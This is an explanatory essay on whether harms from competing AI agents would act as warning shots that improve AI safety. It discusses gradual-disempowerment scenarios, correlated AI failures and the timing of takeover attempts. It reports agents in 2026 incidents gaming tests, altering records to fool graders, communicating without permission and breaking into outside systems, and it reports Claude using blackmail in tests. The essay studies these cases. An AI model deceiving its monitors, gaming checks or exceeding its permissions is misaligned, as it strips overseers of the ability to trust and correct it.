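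| Unexpected | Uncertain: regulators expect it more than the public does | Fail: people are used to scams | Pass: most people don't expect software that nobody can switch off |
| Attributed to AI | Uncertain: human traders and bad economic news would share the blame | Uncertain: victims often can't tell whether they dealt with an agent | Pass: the agents are plainly AI, even if nobody knows who launched them |
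| Backlash | Fail: people would probably blame banks and traders | Fail: banks would buy more AI to detect it | Uncertain: people might blame whoever launched or hosted the agents |
| Response available | Pass: regulators can halt trading | Pass: banks can check identities and delay payments | Uncertain: cloud companies can check customers, but nobody can recall an open model |

A ready response can be a disadvantage if it solves a different problem. Regulators already know how to halt trading, so after a crash they would probably tighten the rules for trading halts and leave the agents' training alone. Fraud is the most likely of the three harms and the least useful as a warning.

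The rogue population is the best candidate because it fails no test, but six of its grades are uncertain. If those six were independent and each had an even chance of turning out well, all six would do so less than 2% of the time. But they are linked. If the agents shut down a large hospital, the event would be both visceral and sudden, and a backlash would be more likely.

The hardest requirement for a useful warning may be that it comes early enough. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* distinguishes extinction from an earlier point of no return, which people might pass without noticing. One researcher told its author that he would change his mind if an AI took control of a data centre, by which time it would probably be too late. In the forecasting study the post cites, discovering an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown would raise sceptics' estimate of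 the risk only from 0.1% to 1%.

The same study found that sceptics would barely raise their estimate after far more destructive warnings. This may be because they expected society to respond so strongly that the danger would shrink again, rather than because they would ignore the warnings. According to someone involved in the study, participants who were initially more worried would lower their estimate after such warnings, apparently because they expected a strong response.

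## The case that the damage would be gradual and become normal

All these forecasts of how people would react assume there will be an event to react to. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories in which no such event happens until it is too late. In these stories, the catastrophe is the competition between AI-run organisations itself, which looks like prosperity for most of each story.

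### A process that doesn't depend on who carries it out

A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result whichever parties carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead without changing where the group ends up. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

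In an economy, competition is the feedback that keeps such a process on course. Suppose ten logistics companies each have a manager who takes a day to approve a contract, and an AI could do it in a minute. Whichever company automates first wins customers, and the other nine have to copy it or shrink. If a court shuts that company down, its customers go to the next-fastest one. This is a social dilemma like the overloaded freight server, but it lasts for years and changes who makes the decisions.

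Critch doesn't think all such processes are bad. Competition to find better ways of regulating AI, for example, could protect people just as persistently.

### The production web

Critch's main story goes like this:

1. Technology companies sell AI assistants that recommend business decisions. Managers discover that the assistants can run their staff directly.
2. Companies that automate their management negotiate faster and make more deals, so the rest automate too or fall behind.
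3. Mostly automated companies in materials, property, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing trade more and more with one another. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
4. One of them develops an AI engineer that can improve the AI managers. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the workers, who get generous retirement packages.
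5. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail.
6. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and can't stop them.
7. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

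Until the sixth step, almost everyone who might object benefits from the arrangement. Owners make money, former workers have their payoffs, and shoppers get cheap goods. The low prices also make it hard to take the companies to court, because competition cases depend on showing harm to consumers. Nothing happens quickly enough to meet MIRI's test of suddenness.

Changing the details makes little difference. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. In the fastest version, the point of no return comes after little more than a year. By the end of that year, automated organisations are building 100,000 free houses a day, and some religious leaders call it a miracle. Worried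 officials struggle to organise against something that appears to do so much good.

An investigator could blame the outcome on the combined behaviour of many AIs, with none of them mainly responsible, or on the competitive pressure that shaped them all. Critch considers both explanations correct. The remedy for the first is to give every AI a strong preference against harming humanity, and the remedy for the second is to reduce the pressure. He thinks people will probably need both.

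### Does the story need misalignment?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised the main objection in the discussion below Critch's post. He asked why any company would pursue production for its own sake if its AIs were aligned with its shareholders. He argued that an aligned company would automate just as fast and join the same network of trades, but would use the proceeds for its owners. If oxygen ran short, its AI managers would work as hard to secure it as they did to get electricity for the factories. An aligned AI chief executive would also warn the board about where things were heading and try to reach an agreement with other companies.

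Christiano thought that looking after people would cost too little to be much of a competitive disadvantage. Suppose most investors save 99% of their income, while one saves 95% and spends the difference on human needs. He estimated that this investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate, the fall is only about 31%, which strengthens his point.

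Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his version, the AI chief executive starts out well aligned and meets the board regularly so that the directors can correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act without them. It warns them that its decisions will drift from what they want, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards never agree to stop.

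Such drift could become large before anyone noticed. If each quarter's concessions reduced the match between a company's decisions and its owners' wishes by 2%, less than half of the original match would remain after ten years, even though no single quarter's decline would have justified an emergency meeting.

Christiano answered that an AI that keeps the board happy while moving further from what the board wants is a textbook case of misalignment. Another participant added that only a few governments would need to agree on a slowdown, and that truthful AI advisers would warn those governments' leaders that they were about to die. Critch thought each step might be too small to get those leaders to negotiate.

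Christiano is right about the ending, since no board intended to run out of oxygen. But Critch explains why boards might knowingly tolerate slightly misaligned AIs, and this matters for the argument that harm could lead to better AI safety. A company that investigates its own AI could find and fix a fault that lies in the AI itself. But if competition keeps the fault in place, the company could find it and still be unable to fix it without losing ground to competitors.

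### Disasters that people notice and fix

Soon afterwards, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), where "outer" means that the fault lies in the goal developers train the AIs to pursue. His story is a harder test for the hopeful view than Critch's, because it has plenty of warnings and people act on them.

In the story, AIs run factories, design robots and manage investments. People soon can't follow the AIs' plans, so they judge them by whether the money arrives, the products sell and the cities stay safe in war games. Several things go wrong, and each time people find a sensible fix.

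| What goes wrong | How people fix it |
|---|---|
| An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme | Training penalises investments that later turn out to be fraudulent |
| A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist | Training uses the corrected figures and adds a large penalty |
| In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because the messages coming out of it still look fine | Commanders also check satellites and other sources |
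| Untraceable drones threaten cities with theft, kidnapping and extortion | New surveillance and record-keeping make somebody answerable for each drone |

In this scenario, nearly every step of the hopeful argument holds. Many AIs do limited damage, people notice it and blame AI, and they respond competently. The repairs even stop the same disaster from happening twice. But the AIs learn from them to avoid anything that people will later recognise as a problem. As long as people understand what is going on, that is almost as good as avoiding harm. It is much less reassuring once machines have built the sensors and other machines interpret the readings.

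A clean record could mislead people. Suppose AIs know 100 ways to inflate a company's profits, and inspectors can recognise 90 of them. After enough penalties, the AIs use only the other ten, and reported fraud falls to zero. If a later generation knows 1,000 ways and better inspectors can recognise 900, reported fraud is still zero, but there are now 100 ways to cheat undetected.

People in Christiano's story also train AIs to act as watchdogs and explain what could go wrong. At first the warnings lead to real improvements, but later nobody can tell which ones are true. Some AI auditors never find a problem, while more sceptical ones always find one but can't demonstrate it in terms people would understand. People become numb to the warnings, and ignoring any single one would even be reasonable. If a watchdog raised 1,000 alarms a year and only ten were real, an official who ignored any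 one of them would have a 99% chance of being right.

For a while people can still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would give up its military power. Eventually the machines disable or deceive the sensors, seize the data centres and stop or kill anyone who interferes. No report ever shows a problem. Experts aren't surprised, and they can't point to one event that people should have prevented.

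One reader asked why an inspector AI wouldn't earn a reward by exposing the plan. Christiano agreed that it would if people could understand the evidence, but his story assumes that they can't. He didn't present the story as his main prediction. In the story, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expected, and he placed it at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count. He expected people to have more time than they do in the story, and AIs to help with alignment research.

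He also thought society would probably be less organised than this, with AIs committing fraud and theft everywhere and the systems for correcting it breaking down much earlier. If the AIs developed goals other than looking good to people, he would usually expect failure to come sooner. Both changes would make the danger more visible, but a society that can't stop ordinary fraud would struggle to act on the warning.

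### Losing influence without an accident

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to culture and government. It points out that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who can refuse an order. States that get most of their revenue from oil depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If AIs did most of the work, every state could end up in that position, even if each AI did exactly what it was told.

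The early stages could be pleasant, with fast growth, less crime and better public services, even as people made a smaller share of the decisions. Some fixes would move the problem instead of solving it. If a government taxed AI companies and paid the money to citizens, citizens would keep their incomes but would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

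In 2024, Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. In a 2021 discussion, he had put the chance of a similar outcome at 10% or more. Neither figure comes from a model, so the change shows only that he had become much more worried.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's influence without waiting for a disaster, using measures such as AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AIs make. These would reveal a slow change that accidents would not reveal, although somebody would still have to decide what level was too high.

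Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), thinks the most convincing versions of this scenario either need misaligned AI or leave power with a small group of people. When wages disappear, people will still own the companies, and governments could heavily tax any AIs that earned money. The heads of the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AIs to warn them, and these leaders would be few enough to strike a deal. He guesses that if researchers solved alignment, everyone losing power would still be possible, but ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power.

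Davidson also sees the slowness as an advantage, because people can study a gradual problem as it develops and use powerful AI to respond, whereas they may have no second chance against a takeover. He doubts that AIs would stay slightly misaligned for years, because millions of them would be working on alignment and would be either aligned enough to improve it or misaligned enough to sabotage the work.

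One of the paper's authors has argued elsewhere that companies and states deploy most AIs, so AIs aligned with those institutions will serve people only as well as the institutions do. But Davidson himself gives the more troubling answer to his point about time. Trying to make the scenario as plausible as he can, he imagines about 20 leading AI companies whose customers increasingly prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the risks. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, and dismiss rigorous studies showing that their AIs reason badly. Truthful AIs are still sold, but fewer and fewer people want them. Extra time wouldn't help people who no longer saw the change as a problem.

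In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the risks worse but leave out feedback that slows them down, such as protests and strikes. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have gone on strike for limits on AI. The workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He adds that even lay-offs AI didn't cause can turn people against it.

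This is a good reason to doubt that large losses would become normal, but a weaker reason to expect better alignment. The loom-breakers had little lasting effect, as Jedlička acknowledges, and rules that protect screenwriters' jobs don't change what AIs try to do.

### Telling learning from patching

A patch stops a failure that people have already seen, while healthy learning also makes other failures less likely, including kinds that nobody has seen yet. For example, companies now usually patch their public models to keep the hostile personality of Microsoft's chatbot Sydney from appearing, but Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of text were enough to bring it out in Meta's Llama 3.1.

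Anthropic's *teaching claude why* describes attempts to correct Claude after it resorted to blackmail in tests. Training Claude on situations very similar to the tests made blackmail much rarer but didn't improve its results on a separate alignment assessment. Anthropic considers such training risky because it hides misalignment without removing much of it. Claude's alignment did improve when Anthropic trained it on documents about its constitution, which sets out how it should behave, and on stories about AIs acting admirably, even though neither resembled the tests. Examples of good behaviour often weren't enough, and Anthropic got its best results when it taught Claude to explain why the behaviour was good.

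A developer under pressure could easily choose the wrong repair. Suppose a model cheats 10% of the time both on a familiar test and on one that its developers have kept out of training. One repair cuts the rate to 1% on the familiar test but leaves it at 10% on the other, while a second repair cuts both to 4%. The second is better, but a company that looks only at the familiar test will choose the first and lose its clearest sign that anything is still wrong. Keeping some tests out of training helps only until someone trains on them, so developers need a steady supply of new ones.

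Another check is whether the people who investigate one incident can predict what kind will come next. If they can, they have probably understood the cause, but if every incident surprises them as much as the last, they are probably just patching, however quickly they do it. In Christiano's story, people can improve their sensors only by anticipating problems or by recognising which warnings are real, and they are too slow at both.

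Repairs can also make a system harder to understand. Critch notes that when a system's parts depend closely on one another, fixing a problem often means adding more dependencies, which then need fixes of their own. A company that responds to each incident by adding another AI monitor may have fewer incidents for years while its engineers understand less and less of the systems they run.

Some repairs leave the main danger in place because it comes from how the parties respond to each other. In another of Critch's stories, two countries each set up a system that automatically retaliates against attacks, and a false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. Better sensors would make false alarms less likely, but both countries would still be ready to destroy each other if one occurred.

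## Would failures come early and separately, or late and together?

Even fixing the real cause of a failure helps only if people have time to do it between the first failure and the worst one. titotal expects them to have years, because he thinks AIs plotting against people would misjudge their chances in different ways and so attack at different times. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2020 that advanced AIs will be too similar to fail separately. If he is right, people will face either very little misalignment or a great deal of it at once.

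### Why advanced AIs might all be alike

Hubinger begins by arguing that training an advanced AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has trained one can run many copies and has little reason to train another for each new job. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy or license that AI than to build their own. A government that doesn't trust a foreign product may still build its own, but it will probably copy a method that has already worked, because a failed attempt would be so expensive.

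The first advanced AI will help build its successors, which may therefore inherit its faults. Less careful developers will eventually build AIs that match the first one, but by then the leading AIs will be well ahead of anything those developers can make.

The many owners in a multipolar world could therefore all have what is effectively one kind of AI. Hubinger thinks this is quite plausible even if AI develops slowly. He expects the AIs in such a world to be either mostly aligned or mostly misaligned, with little chance of a mix.

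That would undermine titotal's argument, because an AI whose rivals and successors share its goals loses little by waiting. Similar AIs should also find it easy to cooperate. Hubinger expects them to wait for the best moment and then act together, which would leave people with no warning and perhaps no way to recover.

One critic asked in what way the AIs would be alike, since companies may use the same algorithms but fine-tune their AIs (train them further for particular jobs) on very different data. Hubinger replied that once an AI can do almost anything, fine-tuning mostly determines which task it does and doesn't change its underlying goals. But Anthropic improved Claude's alignment with extra training on documents about its constitution, so later training can change more than the choice of task.

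The critic also pointed out that people are built alike and still fight. Even two identical AIs can have opposing interests if they work for different owners, as when two hospitals' purchasing agents both want the last box of a drug. Hubinger accepted this but expected such conflicts to be less dangerous than one between aligned and misaligned AIs.

Similarity doesn't rule out every warning either. A crude AI could do obvious harm, a misaligned one could bungle its plan, or researchers could catch one in the laboratory. Hubinger agreed that similarity makes no difference to what researchers find in the laboratory, but he thought people would react more strongly to a disaster. He noted that engineers can study meltdowns in a test reactor, but that this is not the same as having Chernobyl as an example.

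Another participant in the discussion restated the argument in terms of three skills: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether a takeover would succeed. If AIs learn to deceive people and judge their chances before they are able to take over, the first attempt will probably succeed, even if all three skills improve gradually. This version requires every AI that might attempt a takeover to judge its chances well. The AIs don't have to be alike, but similar AIs are more likely to all meet this requirement or all fail it.

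### What a shared error does to the first attack

titotal's simulation of 1,000 plotting AIs assumes that they guess independently how long they need to prepare. The calculation below is this reference's own. It keeps his figures (a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of two) but makes part of each AI's error common to all of them, as it might be if they had learned from the same data.

The correlation between guesses, *ρ*, measures how much of the variation they share, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula for the most extreme of many independent draws from a bell curve. For 1,000 draws, the lowest is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean. The shared part of the error moves all the guesses together and averages out over many runs, so only the separate part makes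 one AI attack before the rest:

average time of first attack = 10 − 2 × 3.24 × √(1 − *ρ*)

| Correlation between guesses | Average time of first attack | Average time from first to hundredth attack | Chance that no AI attacks before year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 years | 3.9 years | Practically zero |
| 0.4 | 5.0 years | 3.0 years | Under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 6.4 years | 2.1 years | 2% |
| 0.9 | 7.9 years | 1.2 years | 14% |

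The first row is slightly earlier than the 3.8 years that titotal reported because his figure is the most common result, not the average.

A correlation of 0.9 delays the average first attack from about three and a half years to about eight. If the chance of victory grows as it does in titotal's earlier model, that delay raises the first attacker's chance of winning from under 1% to about 20%. People also have less time to learn from the first attack before many others follow.

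The shared error can make all the AIs overconfident or all of them cautious. In about one run in 16 at that correlation, they are all so overconfident that the first attack comes before year five. In one run in seven, they are all so cautious that none attacks until at least one is fully prepared. Whether any AI is rash therefore depends on luck, whereas people could count on at least one rash AI if the guesses were independent.

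AIs could also correct for overconfidence. Experienced bidders at an auction bid less because they know that the winner is often whoever most overestimated the prize's value. Similarly, an AI that knew the first attacker is usually the most overconfident could add a few years to its own estimate. If every AI did so, the first attack would come later even without any shared error.

### How far models make the same mistakes

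Researchers have measured shared errors on exam questions and forecasts, which are only a rough guide to how AIs would judge a takeover. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

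Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the quarter of applicants they rank highest. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, because the models tended to reject the same people even though the firms decided separately.

Forecasts are closer to the guesses in titotal's model because forecasting errors vary in size. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If the errors of the 1,000 AIs in titotal's model had a correlation of 0.77, the first attack would come at 6.9 years on average.

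Copies of a single model are more alike than models from different families. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested small models on questions about common misconceptions. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. They used a standard formula to convert such correlations into an effective number of independent forecasters:

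effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

By this formula, 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.9 are worth about 1.1 independent ones. Even at 0.40 they are worth only 2.5.

Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour answers that people prefer. In one model it raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80. Developers use this training to make models behave as intended, so a common alignment technique may also make AIs more likely to fail together. The study used questions that many people get wrong, which may have exaggerated the similarity.

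Taking a majority vote among several models doesn't always help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A company that uses one AI to check another could have the same problem. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when similar agents all fail in the same way, their agreement can look like confirmation, and recommends treating unanimous answers to unfamiliar questions as a possible warning sign.

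Some pairs of models fail much more independently than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by testing how much a compression program could shorten one model's text using patterns from another's. Beyond what chance would produce, the least similar pairs shared about half as many wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Whether two models' answers had similar meanings made almost no difference to how many wrong answers they shared. Buying from two suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee independence, but a buyer could look for models that fail differently.

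How alike the models seem also depends on how much agreement is expected by chance. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two unrelated students will both do badly on the hardest exam questions. Adjusting for question difficulty removed much of the apparent similarity between models, and some pairs even looked slightly less alike than expected by chance. But this adjustment can also hide real similarity, because a blind spot shared by nearly all the models makes a question look hard. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when compared only with one another, but their similarity showed up once the comparison included more varied models.

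This objection matters more for explaining why models agree than for predicting when the first attack will come. If every AI underestimates a takeover because the question is hard, they still share the error and will tend to attack at about the same time.

A more serious difficulty is that models can make the same mistakes without having the same goals. In tests of whether agents would take harmful actions on their own initiative, *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) found misalignment rates from 22% to 98%. Model families also showed opposite tendencies in scenarios about loyalty and self-preservation. All the models misbehaved to some extent, but less alike than one would expect from Hubinger's argument. His argument concerns much more advanced AIs, though, and the finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes suggests that the differences could shrink.

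### What the incidents of 2026 add

About 1,200 of the agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 communicated with one another without permission, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three outside researchers who investigated at OpenAI's offices, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were mainly trying to get passing scores on their tests.

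This is good evidence that misaligned agents can fail early and in public. They did something ambitious and forbidden while people could still stop them, without waiting to be sure they would get away with it. Their behaviour counts against the view that AIs would hide all serious misbehaviour until they were unbeatable.

But although the failure came early, as titotal predicted, the agents failed together, much as Hubinger predicted similar AIs would. They belonged to one developer and ran on a small number of models. They cooperated with strangers within hours, and some risked failing their own tasks to help the rest. They sometimes got in one another's way, but through disputes within a shared project rather than competition between owners.

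titotal suggested that an AI might report its rivals to people in order to seem trustworthy. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cotra said that the agents she studied rarely considered telling anyone what was happening, and that those who did consider it decided against it. They had little reason to report the others, because they all stood to gain from the same cheating.

Three other developers disclosed smaller incidents, which the newsletter Big Technology listed in September:

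- Anthropic reported in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems in three incidents during security tests. It disclosed a fourth case in September.
- Google revealed in September that Gemini models had got into three companies' systems during a test in May. It said the models stopped once they recognised that the targets were real.
- Meta disclosed in August that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a test and changed its database.

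The similar incidents at four AI developers were not fully independent warnings. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic traced theirs to tests accidentally left connected to the internet, while OpenAI's agents had worked around restrictions. The same outside firm, Irregular, was involved in tests for Google, Meta and Anthropic, so part of the similarity came from a shared contractor, not from the models.

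The models still contributed to the harm, since an AI that finds itself online by accident doesn't have to break into anything. According to Google, its models behaved better once they understood the situation. Better test arrangements would have prevented all three companies' incidents, but they wouldn't have made the models less willing to attack a target they believed to be fictional.

These incidents were early but not always visible. Google's case took about four months to become public. They support the claim that AIs will misbehave before they can take over. But none involved agents from different developers harming people by competing with one another, so they don't show whether competition makes AIs misbehave sooner.

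### Whether July was the last clear warning

Cotra told Patel that the July incident might be the clearest warning people ever get that they are losing control of AI. The agents were capable enough to carry out a complicated plan but seemed uninterested in hiding it from people. They tried to alter records of their actions only because they expected an automated grader to check the records. Cotra thinks that if the agents had expected people to check, they could have put the same effort into deceiving those people, without being any more capable.

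She expects later agents to pay more attention to people, perhaps because companies will train them partly on human judgments. Their misbehaviour might also stay inside the company. She is most worried about a group of agents that secretly uses a developer's computers and interferes with the training of new models. Such a group could do far more damage than the July agents without attacking an outside company, so outsiders might not know there was anything to investigate.

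Investigators might not understand what they find either. Cotra and her colleagues relied heavily on one of OpenAI's own models to read the records, and she said they had no protection against it lying to them. For now, agents reason largely in English, so people can check some of the records themselves. If future agents reasoned in a form people can't read, investigators would have to trust another AI's account.

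The July incident may not remain the clearest warning. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) argues that little about the incident was new and that it is more useful to ask why this one made an impression. If similar evidence already existed, the incident was less of a lucky accident than it seems, and more such evidence could follow. The disclosures in August and September fit this view, although none was as striking.

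Having many agents also makes it less likely that a given clear warning will be the last. Suppose 20 serious incidents happen every year, and each has a 10% chance of being as clear as the one in July. If the chances are independent, at least one incident will be that clear in 88% of years. But if all the agents come from similar training and are equally good at hiding, there might be a 10% chance in a given year that they all give themselves away and a 90% chance that none does. So Cotra's prediction is more convincing if Hubinger is right about how similar the agents are.

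For the same reason, Patel thinks many independently trained models could help, because one might report a conspiracy that the others had joined. Cotra doubts that openly available models could keep the leading ones in check, because the open models will be much less capable. She thinks they are more useful for research, because outsiders can run experiments on them. OpenAI withdrew one of the models involved in July, so nobody could rerun it to find out what had made it cheat. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and examine their training data.

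Some readers of Patel's account of the incident objected that he was treating code as if it had desires. If the agents had no lasting goals, there would be less reason to expect their successors to hide. Cotra answered that describing agents in terms of goals helps people predict what they will do, just as it helps to describe a company as wanting profit. She added that the agents' goals may be very unlike human ones, so it is hard to be confident in any prediction about them, including that they will learn to hide.

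### How much time people would have to learn

Faster progress shortens every step in the hopeful argument except the ones people have to carry out. If everything in the 1,000-AI model happened five times as fast, an AI would need two years to prepare instead of ten. The average gap between the first attack and the point at which an AI is fully prepared would shrink from about six and a half years to 16 months if the AIs' guesses were independent, and from two years to five months if the guesses had a correlation of 0.9.

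Five months is long enough for an investigation, since Wijk and colleagues published their findings about six weeks after the period they studied. But five months is probably too short to pass a law, or to change how a company trains its models and check the result on several new generations.

Patel thinks the period in which AIs rapidly improve their own successors may not begin in earnest until the 2030s, and Cotra gives a wide range of dates. But Cotra thinks agents will probably be able to set up a hidden group inside an AI company within six months of the interview, unless security improves dramatically. If both are right, misbehaviour could become hard to see within months, years before the most dangerous AIs arrive.

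The public also sees progress late. Patel noted that the best public model when they spoke had been in use inside Anthropic since February, about six months earlier. People may therefore learn from an accident about a model that its developer has already replaced internally. If the developer fixes only the public model, the newer one may still have the fault.

Faster progress has some advantages for learning from failures. More agents doing more work will cause more incidents to learn from, and AIs can read records far faster than people. A company that trains a new model every few weeks can also try a repair sooner. But these advantages depend on whether people can trust the AIs that investigate, and similar AIs may have the same reasons to overlook a fault.

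Slower progress wouldn't guarantee a warning. Cotra thinks more time would give people more chances to notice a hidden group of agents, but she isn't sure they would catch one even with twice as long. The agents would also have more time to hide the evidence, and people would be handing more work to AIs in the meantime.

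## Did people take the 2026 incidents as evidence about alignment?

The July attack on Hugging Face was an early failure that people had time to study, but they disagreed about what had failed. Investigators will build a better sandbox if they blame the sandbox, or change how the company trains the agents if they blame the agents' goals. Only the change in training would support the last step of the argument that harm from competing agents leads to better AI safety.

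### A misaligned agent or a badly sealed test

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced a "security incident during model evaluation". Five weeks later, it published an account that identified gaps in its safeguards and four kinds of misalignment: cheating for a better score, persisting with apparently impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI also found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training had reinforced it. Alignment researchers hope to get this kind of detail from an accident because it points to something they can change.

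Several safety researchers had reached a similar conclusion within a day. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI systems for safety. He said the attack should make people take loss of control seriously, because no human was involved, nobody intended it and it did real harm. Peter Wallich, who used to work at the UK's AI Security Institute, said until recently people had often dismissed misalignment as science fiction.

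Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists the mitigating factors: the agents were taking a hacking test, OpenAI had turned off some of their usual restrictions, and the test environment may have been badly built. But the essay rejects the excuse that the AI was only doing what it was told, because the same could be said of the hypothetical AI that turns the world into paperclips.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, considers all this a matter of engineering. *Segurança de agentes de IA é problema de engenharia solucionável* (2026) reports that he told CNBC agent safety is "technically solvable". He said developers should first remove all of an agent's permissions and then grant only those that each task needs. *Don't ship the product* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang told the journalist Ezra Klein the incident had revealed two engineering problems, containment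 and alignment. By alignment he meant making clear to an agent what it must not do to achieve its goal.

Huang didn't deny that alignment had failed, but he made the failure sound much easier to fix than safety researchers think it is. OpenAI's evidence partly supports him. In later tests, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and controls that ChatGPT's customers get. But if 10% of 10,000 agents would otherwise break in, a hundredfold drop would still leave ten that do, and any one of them could show the others how.

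Some of the agents also seemed to know where the limits were. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another held back until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then carried on. Other agents refused to take part. A clearer rule might have helped some of the agents that took part, but training had not made them follow the rules they already recognised.

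Security specialists mostly focused on the sandbox. Jake Williams of IANS Research strongly suspected that controls had failed in OpenAI's testing lab, and asked why any business would trust the company with sensitive data again. Sridhar Iyer of the network security company Versa said that controls must be outside the model and work regardless of the instructions it has received.

According to The Indian Express, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who had doubted that more capable AI would necessarily escape human control, take a position between these two. They concede that they underestimated how much companies would neglect basic precautions, and that agents have become better at exploiting weak ones. But they don't think people are losing control, because the agents were still trying to finish tasks people had set, people could intervene, and the agents showed little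 sign of lasting goals. They think safety needs both better alignment and stronger outside controls.

Both readings can be true, since the weak sandbox let the agents out and their misalignment explains what they did next. But someone who only wants to prevent a repeat can fix either cause, and a sandbox is usually easier to fix than a training method.

Competition may be another cause. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter saying that competitive pressure keeps any one company from slowing down on its own. When Klein asked Huang about the letter, Huang answered that nobody was forcing the companies to release untested products. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) quotes him as saying that a company that can't contain its experiments should shut down. If the employees are right, a company could understand exactly what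 went wrong in July and still rush its next model to keep up with competitors.

### Interests behind the readings

Even people who called the incident a warning shot meant different things by it. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) used the phrase to urge better defences for hospitals, utilities and banks. Officials also wrote mainly about security and management. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* quotes two letters to OpenAI from 3 August. In one, the leaders of a congressional cybersecurity subcommittee questioned how rigorously the company secured and monitored its testing environments. In the other, state attorneys general complained of a lack of "reasonable controls or oversight". A company could address both concerns without changing how it trains its models.

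People also tended to see the fault that their own work addresses. Hobbhahn's company tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and Versa sells network security. Hugging Face's chief executive, whose company hosts open models, said defenders need unrestricted open models because closed ones often refuse to analyse an attack.

Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Huang said on 10 September that the cybersecurity industry was stirring up fear because it was about to launch products. Eighteen days later, Nvidia launched a safety platform for agents. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) reports that a Nvidia executive said the platform could have stopped the July breach. A commercial interest like this doesn't make a diagnosis wrong, but it makes the number of experts on each side weak evidence of which side is right.

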